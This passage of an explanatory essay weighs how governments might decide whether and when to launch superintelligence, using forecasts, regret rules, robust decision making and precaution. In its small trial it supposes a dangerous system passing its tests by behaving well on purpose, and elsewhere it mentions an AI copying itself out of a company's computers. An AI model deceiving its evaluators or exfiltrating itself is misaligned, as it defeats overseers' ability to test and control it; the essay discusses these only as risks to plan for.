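| Jones, γ = 3, faster growth only | 1.9% | Inside the range |

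The forecasts are precise enough to choose between now and never in the top three rows, but not in the other two. But the third row's result is less certain than it looks, because the forecasts include the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence by 2100. If an expert who forecasts a 12% risk thinks there is only a 40% chance that anybody will build one, her estimate of the risk given a launch is 30%, just over the cutoff.

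Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that governments need to know how much a policy would change the risk. Forecasters can estimate the risk from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it, or from climate change if nobody tries to cut emissions, and then estimate the effect of trying. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable anyway to sell them. Comparing two specific pathways, such as racing and a brief pause, removes the need for a baseline, and an error that affects both estimates equally won't change which pathway looks safer.

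### How good the methods are

Narayanan and Kapoor treat the forecasts as a group, but some methods of forecasting are better than others. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard, and rated ten methods. The ratings are informal, and these are the ones for methods that researchers have applied or proposed applying to AI:

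| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |

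About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on subjective opinion without direct reference to data or a model. Beard and colleagues also found that researchers kept repeating poor estimates when better ones existed. Even with the same simple model, two groups' estimates of the risk of a pandemic from influenza research differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

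Beard and colleagues recommended structured elicitation for AI in particular. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament used a similar approach two years later, but months of discussion barely changed the forecasts. Better procedures can remove some errors, such as misread questions, but can't supply missing evidence. In 2026, Jackson and colleagues still found few methods for assigning probabilities to catastrophic AI scenarios.

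An easier improvement is to report confidence separately from probability, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. A minister who read "3%, low confidence" would know that the figure could easily change. Two risks estimated at 3% may need different policies if further research is likely to change only one of the estimates.

In *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, a Global Catastrophic Risk Institute summary of a reply to the review, Seth Baum notes that the methods with the best results tend to be the hardest to use. He therefore advises analysts to quantify a risk only when the number could affect a decision. A measure that reduces the risk and has no drawbacks is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accept the trade-off but think researchers could easily get better results with methods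 that are also easier to use.

Baum adds that decision-makers often care less about the final number than about what they can learn from the analysis. Barrett and Baum similarly recommend identifying the inputs that matter most, because pooling experts' estimates can hide disagreements about basic assumptions. This is a good defence of building models, as the fault tree for Bostrom and Goertzel shows. But defending models this way means giving up the claim that the final probability should guide policy, so it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The lessons also depend on the model's structure, so a tree that leaves out gradual loss of control won't draw anyone's attention to it.

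### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Suppose a developer presents an argument that its superintelligence has only a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

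P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is, then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001, or about one in 10,000.

The risk is a hundred times the developer's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

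Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in the background theory, in the model and in the calculations. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the physics but left an important reaction out of their model, and the explosion was about two to four times as powerful as they had predicted. Calculation errors are common. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. The literature on superintelligence contains such errors too. Jones, for example, compared a single year of costs with ten years of safety spending.

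Long arguments offer more opportunities for error. One safety analysis for a particle collider in New York took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion a year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case. The Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because nobody would be here to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still extremely low.

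A possible flaw in an argument should raise the probability estimate only if the event would be more likely were the argument wrong. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of a lottery, where the chance that someone has misunderstood how it works is no reason to think that Bob in particular is more likely to win. Ord and colleagues concentrate on very low estimates because almost any alternative would be higher. By the same reasoning, doubt about the argument should lower an estimate that is close to 100%.

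| Estimate if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 1% | 1% | 4.96% |
| 5% | 50% | 1% | 3% |
| 5% | 50% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 95% | 50% | 20% | 57.5% |

Arguments about superintelligence are much more likely to be flawed than calculations in physics, so the lower rows are more relevant to estimates such as Carlsmith's 5%. In those rows, the total depends heavily on the risk if the argument is flawed, which can't be derived from the argument itself. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that anyone who allows for such mistakes ends up guessing. Ord and colleagues agree that the risk if the argument is flawed is very hard to estimate, but even rough values can show that a claimed risk of one in a million isn't credible.

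The remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each of two independent arguments has a 1% chance of being flawed, both will be flawed in one case in 10,000, and the developer's total risk falls to about two in a million. True independence is hard to achieve if the same company writes both arguments or both rely on the same tests.

The formula also affects how strict a safety standard can be. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk from a species-threatening AI. If the risk would be 1% when the safety argument is flawed, a developer would need to be at least 99.999% sure that the argument was sound to meet this limit. No existing method could justify that confidence, so the standard would amount to a ban.

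### Extreme stakes

Even a small error in a probability matters if the possible loss has no limit. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman published his "dismal theorem", using climate change as the main example. He assumed that people have limited data on how badly the economy could be damaged, so the probability of extreme losses falls only slowly as the losses grow, which statisticians call a fat tail. If people are also averse enough to losing their last remaining consumption, the expected loss is infinite, and society should give up almost anything today to reduce it.

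For example, suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of occurring. If it occurs, there is a one-in-two chance that it halves consumption once, a one-in-four chance that it does so twice, a one-in-eight chance that it does so three times, and so on. At γ = 2, the utility of consumption c is −1/c, so each further halving is twice as bad. It is also half as likely, so every level of severity subtracts 0.01 from expected utility, and there are infinitely many levels. An analyst who includes only the first ten levels gets a total loss of 0.1, and one who includes the first hundred gets a loss of 1.

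The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such a utility function would pay almost anything to remove a tiny chance of extinction from any source, and no society behaves that way.

Weitzman's theorem would not help a government choose between launching and waiting. If both carry some chance of extinction and extinction is infinitely bad, both have an infinite expected loss, so expected value can't rank them. Bostrom's and Jones's models avoid this problem because they treat extinction as a large but finite loss.

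Vast but finite stakes cause a similar difficulty. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward later. However little the victim believes him, the stranger can promise a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Narayanan and Kapoor think a similar argument, which counts everyone who might ever live, persuades some researchers that preventing extinction from AI should be society's top priority.

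The promised benefits of superintelligence raise the same problem. Suppose a launch would almost certainly kill all 8 billion people but had a one-in-a-billion chance of creating 10²⁰ good lives that would not otherwise exist. The expected gain is 100 billion lives, so a simple calculation favours the launch. An opponent could use the same numbers against a launch that was almost certainly safe but had a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing those lives. Nobody can estimate either probability well enough to act on it.

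Ord and colleagues address the worry that their approach would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove it harmless. They answer that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. This argument works less well for superintelligence, which could plausibly bring vast benefits or vast harm, with no reason to expect the two to balance.

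Price replies that Pascal's mugging doesn't apply, because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. At the tournament experts' median of 3%, the expected number of deaths among people alive today is 240 million. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it is still about 30 million. This is a good answer for anyone who accepts either forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor accept neither, so for them Price's reply assumes what the forecasters have yet to show.

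Another possible remedy is to ignore every probability below some limit, such as one in a million. But a thousand projects that each stayed just under the limit would together create a risk of almost one in a thousand. Anders Sandberg (2008) worried in a blog post that the set of barely possible catastrophes is so large and vague that people have no rational way to tell which ones they can ignore. Capping how good or bad an outcome can be also stops vast numbers from dominating the calculation, but someone has to justify the cap.

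### Using a range of probabilities

An analyst who doesn't trust any single probability can instead use the set of all probability distributions that are reasonable given the evidence. This approach is called imprecise probability. Beard and colleagues describe a version in which evidence supports a 30% chance that humanity survives the next thousand years and a 10% chance that it doesn't. The other 60% is unassigned, so the probability of extinction could be anywhere from 10% to 70%.

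When new evidence arrives, the analyst applies Bayes' theorem to every member of the set. In the earlier example of a safety test, a pass would turn a range of 10% to 80% into one of about 5% to 67%. But a range of 0% to 100% would stay the same after any number of passes, because someone certain that the system is dangerous would attribute each pass to luck. To learn from such tests, an analyst therefore has to give up the claim of complete ignorance and justify both ends of a narrower range.

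A cautious rule for decisions is to reject an option only if some other option has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Applied to the table of three pathways, with the chance that delay backfires still at 20%, the rule gives:

| Probability that safety is easy | Options rejected | Options left |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 60% | Race, long treaty | Brief pause |
| 30% to 70% | Long treaty | Race, brief pause |
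| 10% to 60% | Race | Brief pause, long treaty |
| 10% to 70% | None | All three |

In the top row, a government can choose the brief pause without settling on an exact probability, so uncertain probabilities can still be useful. In the bottom row, the comparison doesn't help it choose, even though the payoffs and the 20% were fixed in advance. Disagreements about superintelligence are often at least as wide as the range in that row.

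The rule can also permit a plainly bad series of choices, as the philosopher Adam Elga argued in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). Suppose the probability that safety is easy lies between 10% and 70%. One bet pays $15 if safety is easy and loses $10 if it isn't. Another pays $15 if safety isn't easy and loses $10 if it is. Each has a negative expected value under some of the probabilities, so the rule allows a person to refuse both, even though accepting both guarantees a profit of $5.

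Defenders of imprecise probability can reply that people should judge the two bets together. That is harder for a government that makes decisions years apart under different leaders. When no option beats the others under every probability distribution, the government also needs another way to choose, such as comparing how much it might regret each option.

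## Choosing when the probabilities are disputed

Two ministers must choose between racing, a brief pause and a long treaty. They accept all the payoffs in the earlier decision table but disagree about the probabilities. The optimist gives a 70% chance that safety is easy, a 10% chance that it is hard but time helps, and a 20% chance that delay backfires. The pessimist gives the same three cases 20%, 70% and 10%.

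| Pathway | Safety is easy | Safety is hard but time helps | Delay backfires | Expected value, optimist | Expected value, pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 90 | 10 | 60 | **76** | 31 |
| Brief pause | 85 | 50 | 45 | 73.5 | 56.5 |
| Long treaty | 60 | 70 | 20 | 53 | **63** |

The optimist would race and the pessimist would sign the treaty. Averaging their probabilities would favour the brief pause, but that requires a reason to give both opinions equal weight.

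### Regret and the worst case

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) sets out two decision rules that don't require probabilities. Before applying either rule, a decision-maker discards any option if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. This step eliminates none of the three pathways.

Under the maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied, the decision-maker picks the option whose worst payoff is highest. Leonard Savage, another statistician, thought this too pessimistic and in 1951 proposed comparing regrets instead. An option's regret in a given state is the gap between its payoff and the payoff of the best option in that state. Under Savage's minimax-regret rule, the decision-maker picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

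| Pathway | Regret if safety is easy | Regret if safety is hard | Regret if delay backfires | Largest regret | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 10 |
| Brief pause | 5 | 20 | 15 | **20** | **45** |
| Long treaty | 30 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

Both rules favour the brief pause. Its expected value is only 2.5 points lower than that of racing under the optimist's probabilities, and 6.5 points lower than that of the treaty under the pessimist's. The ministers could therefore agree on the pause without settling their argument.

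The rules don't always favour the middle option. Suppose a brief pause is too short to help much when safety is hard, so its payoff in that state is 15 instead of 50. Its largest regret then rises to 55 and its worst payoff falls to 15, and both rules favour the treaty. If the payoff is 25, the worst-payoff rule favours the pause (25 against 20 for the treaty), but the regret rule favours the treaty because the pause has a larger maximum regret (45 against 40). Anyone who recommends the pause as a compromise therefore has to show that a short pause would help when safety is hard.

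### Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making to test strategies against far more than three states. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) start from a candidate strategy and use a computer to look for plausible futures in which it does badly.

The analysts first list the available actions, the uncertainties, the measures of success and the possible relationships between them. The computer then runs each strategy through many futures and calculates its regret by every measure. The analysts study the futures where the regret is large, revise the strategy and run it again. They call a strategy robust if its regret stays small across a wide range of futures and values, even if it is seldom the best.

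Lempert and his coauthors tried this on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. They began with 16 fixed strategies, including one called Slight Speed-Up, which made pollution per unit of output fall one percentage point a year faster than it otherwise would. In three scenarios modelled on another group's work, its regret was small or zero on each of four measures of human welfare.

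It looked much worse when they varied the growth rate and the rate of environmental improvement over 121 combinations. When growth outpaced improvement, the strategy had overwhelming regret on a measure that included environmental quality worldwide. A stronger strategy, Crash Effort, did well in those futures but wasted resources in futures where the problem would largely solve itself. All 16 strategies failed badly in at least one future. The brief pause could also fail badly if tested more widely, since it has so far been tested in only three states.

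Lempert and colleagues eventually preferred an adaptive strategy, which set ten-year environmental milestones and adjusted policy every year to meet them, subject to a limit on costs. They also tested it against surprises that they had asked other colleagues to invent. The strategy still failed in a few futures, and they presented these to decision-makers as a bet to accept or hedge against.

### Signposts and triggers

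An adaptive plan needs signposts and triggers. Signposts are observations that would show which kind of future is arriving, and triggers are the levels at which a planner has promised to change course. For example, a government could pause briefly and then sign the long treaty only if tests indicated that safety was hard. If signing late lowers the treaty's payoff in that state from 70 to 65, and the tests are perfect, the plan's largest regret is 15, compared with 20 for the brief pause alone.

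If the tests are right only 80% of the time in every state, the advantage disappears. The largest expected regret returns to 20 because, in the state where delay backfires, a false alarm leads the government to choose the treaty, which is the worst pathway there.

The capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks are triggers too. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, objects that these triggers are mostly internal to each company and divided by type of hazard. They provide no clear response to, say, an AI that copies itself out of a company's computers but fails to improve itself. False alarms damage the system's credibility, and missed signals let harm build up.

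Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies, cloud providers and government agencies file their responses to specified scenarios in advance, including the thresholds for acting and the resources they would commit. They could lose a bond if they failed to act. The registry would let each party see gaps and conflicts before a crisis, but it would work only if somebody could verify that a trigger had occurred. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants rehearse responding to a national security crisis that is also a signpost on the way to transformative AI.

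Adaptive plans depend on having time to adapt. An essay listed on RAND's *Research and Commentary* page argues that planners for artificial general intelligence (AGI) won't have the time that nuclear strategists had. If takeoff lasted a day, a treaty that took a year to negotiate would be useless as a response, so the signpost would have to come well before takeoff. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends rules that respond quickly to changing conditions, and resources for policymakers to act early and scale up their action.

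### Applications to advanced AI

The clearest application of robust decision making to AI concerns jobs and growth. Sytsma (2025), in *Managing AI's Economic Future*, tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation across thousands of futures. The futures differed in how fast automation spread, how much it raised productivity and how much tasks depended on one another. Sytsma distinguished automating new tasks from improving processes that machines already perform. Whatever the objective, the best packages all included strong incentives to improve existing automation. Whether to also encourage automating new tasks depended mainly on how difficult those tasks were to automate and how quickly their automation would spread without encouragement.

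The measures of success were income growth and inequality, so the result doesn't help much in deciding whether to launch a superintelligence. But it shows that the method can produce a more specific finding than "keep your options open".

Studies of more dangerous developments tend to look for steps worth taking in several futures, without a simulation of this size. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six broad strategies and identifies several "no-regret" steps. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the technology takes, rather than race towards AGI or restrict it. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One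 Future* reports on a July 2026 workshop at which 46 leaders mapped two economic futures and worked back to actions worth taking in either. Two futures are a limited test, since Slight Speed-Up passed three before it failed.

No published study appears to have compared racing, pausing and a long ban across thousands of futures that include catastrophe. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes this kind of work and suggests starting with software for the parts of the problem that interest many AI governance groups. A full study would need to model how rivals respond, how safety research progresses and how treaties break down. It would also need several measures of success, because the parties disagree about values as well as facts.

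### A small trial

We can try the procedure on a small scale with Bostrom's simple model of launch dates. Nine futures combine a risk today of 10%, 50% or 90% with safety research that reduces the risk by 1%, 9.5% or 39% a year. For each future, the formula gives the best launch date and the resulting life expectancy. The regret of any other plan in that future is the number of years of life expectancy it loses compared with launching on the best date.

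Three of the plans below have fixed launch dates. In the other two, the planner first runs tests meant to reveal the risk and the rate of progress, then launches at the best remaining date. The last column shows the results if the tests always wrongly indicate an immediate launch, perhaps because the system behaves well on purpose.

| Plan | Largest regret, accurate tests | Largest regret, misleading tests |
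|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1,017 years | 1,017 years |
| Wait 5 years | 216 years | 216 years |
| Wait 20 years | 465 years | 465 years |
| Test for 2 years, then choose | **57 years** | 429 years |
| Test for 5 years, then choose | 137 years | **216 years** |

Every fixed plan does badly under some assumptions about the risk. Launching now does worst if the risk is 90% and would have fallen quickly, and waiting 20 years does worst if the risk is 10% and hardly falls. Two years of accurate tests remove most of the regret, but a search for cases where this plan still fails turns up a dangerous system that passes its tests. Requiring a wait of at least five years halves the loss in that case, but it means a longer wait if the system was fairly safe all along.

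The trial's only measure is the life expectancy of people alive now. Suppose that the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, and that something else has a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year before the launch.

| Launch date | Life expectancy of people alive now | Humanity's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Now | **700 years** | 50% |
| In 20 years | 517 years | 58% |
| In 170 years | 58 years | **77%** |

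No launch date comes close to the best result on both measures. Robust decision making can find compromises that people with different values overlooked, but there is none here. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, wants experts, decision-makers and the public to deliberate together over several models. The figures in the table would stay the same, but deliberation might change what people are willing to give up.

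### Precaution and keeping options open

A launch that kills everyone is irreversible, unlike a pause, which a government can end. In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) argues that catastrophic and irreversible risk should limit which strategies are permissible. On this view, leaders may favour their own citizens only when choosing among the permissible strategies.

At least one pathway has to be able to meet a limit of this kind. If the two ministers excluded every pathway with a payoff below 40 in at least one state, only the brief pause would remain, and if they raised the limit to 50, no pathway would remain. Precaution therefore needs something like a risk threshold, and precaution can't replace comparing the pathways when all of them are dangerous.

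A pause also has option value, the benefit of being able to choose later with better information. But the options may not stay available without preparation. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) make 23 "low-regret" recommendations for this reason in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* In a blog version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they say they aren't certain that the benefits of slowing automated AI research outweigh the harms. They still want the United States to prepare now, because otherwise it couldn't slow the research in the way they favour. They would restrict only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.

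Waiting may remove the option of an agreement between rivals. In the racing model of Roussel and colleagues, moderate uncertainty about whether anybody can build a superintelligence widens the range of conditions in which pausing is rational. States that become confident they can build one have more reason to race. If that is right, the clearer evidence a government waits for before proposing a mutual pause may also make its rival less interested in one. But uncertainty doesn't always help cooperation. Mengesha cites climate experiments in which players who didn't know where a catastrophic threshold lay stopped contributing to the effort to avoid it, even though they preferred the cooperative outcome.

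The strongest objection to precaution is that delay is also irreversible for the people who die during it, since restarting the project later would not help them. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people would die during a one-year delay.

If launching superintelligence now would save everyone who would otherwise die in the next year, a year's delay would lose 62 million lives. The world has about 8 billion people, so a delay that lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, more than it lost. A reduction of half a point would save only 40 million, which might not be enough unless future people count as well. Bostrom's simple model requires a larger reduction because it gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year. The actual share is about 0.8%, since most people alive now have decades left, so his model probably overstates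 how many lives a short delay would lose.

Both choices involve irreversible losses, but deaths during a delay accumulate year by year, and a government can review the delay as they do, while extinction would leave nobody to review the decision. This difference is a good argument for a limited delay with set dates for reconsidering it, but a poor one for a permanent ban or for waiting after research has stopped reducing the risk.

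Giving up the technology would also have an economic cost. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares a world that limits AI to assistive tools with one that allows autonomous agents able to do tasks at least as well as people. The economy with agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average and is about 3.6 times as large by 2045. The median difference in growth is lower, at 2.6 points, because some simulations with enormous growth raise the average.

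Sytsma calculates that, to be worthwhile, forgoing agents until 2045 would have to bring other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times present annual GDP. Using Jones's figures of $85,000 of GDP per American and $10 million per life, that is equivalent to eliminating a risk of death of about 1% to 2.4%. The comparison assumes that developers have solved the safety problem in the world with agents, so it gives an idea of the economic cost of forgoing them but doesn't estimate how much doing so would reduce the risk.

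### Who chooses the list

A worst-case rule needs no probabilities for the states it considers, but someone still has to choose those states. Dominitz and Manski warn that the chosen action can change markedly depending on which states are included. The table shows how adding or removing states affects the ministers' choice. Its last two rows add a state to the original three, with invented payoffs listed in the order race, pause, treaty.

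| States admitted | Best worst payoff | Smallest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| The original three | Brief pause | Brief pause |
| Without "delay backfires" | Long treaty | Brief pause |
| Without "safety is hard but time helps" | Race | Race |
| With "catastrophe is almost certain" (1, 2, 3) | Long treaty | Brief pause |
| With "only a long delay helps" (5, 10, 65) | Long treaty | Long treaty |

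Maximin bases the whole choice on the state in which catastrophe is almost certain, even though the pathway hardly matters there. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), a paper on infrastructure investment, describes the same weakness. Regret is a better guide here because the three payoffs in that state differ so little. But a state in which one pathway is far better than the others can still overturn a choice based on regret, as in the bottom row.

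Dominitz and Manski describe two opposite mistakes in listing the possible states of the world. People can leave out states out of unfounded certainty, or include so many that they discard credible information. Dominitz and Manski want a realistic list, but concede that it is still difficult to decide which states are realistic.

Another oddity of minimax regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the ranking of the others. Suppose a colleague adds a fifty-year ban to the original table, with payoffs of 40 if safety is easy, 95 if it is hard but time helps, and 10 if delay backfires. The best payoff when safety is hard but time helps is now 95, so the brief pause has a regret of 45 in that state. The treaty's largest regret is still 40, and the ban's is 50. The ministers should now prefer the treaty to the pause, although neither option's payoffs have changed and they have rejected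 the ban.

This is defensible if a fifty-year ban really is possible, because choosing the pause then gives up more than the ministers had realised. But a lobbyist could use the same effect to steer the ministers by proposing a ban that no country would sign, so they should list only options they could carry out. Maximin doesn't have this problem, because adding an option doesn't change the others' worst payoffs. Lempert and colleagues mention other faults that Savage found in his own rule. People can manipulate it by misreporting their beliefs, and a view held by one person can count for as much as a view held by thousands.

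Analysts also judge probabilities when they choose which futures to consider. Lempert and colleagues count a future as plausible if no available information refutes it. As an example of a useful constraint, they suggest that average growth over the whole century is unlikely to exceed 4% a year. That judgement seemed reasonable in 2003, but it would exclude the futures that matter most here, such as a century of the 10% growth that Jones considers possible with AI.

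Counting the futures in which a plan succeeds has a similar problem, because the method of sampling futures acts as a probability distribution even if the analyst never states one. Suppose a launch counts as a success if humanity's chance of survival is above 50%, and the computer samples risks between 0.01% and 100%. If it samples them evenly, launching now succeeds in half of the futures. If it gives equal space to each tenfold range, from 0.01% to 0.1% and so on, launching now succeeds in 92%.

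Lempert and colleagues recommend using probabilities late in the analysis, when only a few uncertainties still matter, and checking how different they would have to be to change the decision. In the small trial, two years of tests fail worst in a future where the risk is 90% and falls by 9.5% a year, and the system passes its tests anyway. A five-year minimum loses the most in a future where the risk is only 10% and falls by 1% a year. If these were the only possible futures, the five-year minimum would be better whenever the first had a probability above about 27%. The two ministers might find it easier to agree on whether that probability is above 27% than on a full set of probabilities, though they would first have to accept that these are the right two futures to compare.
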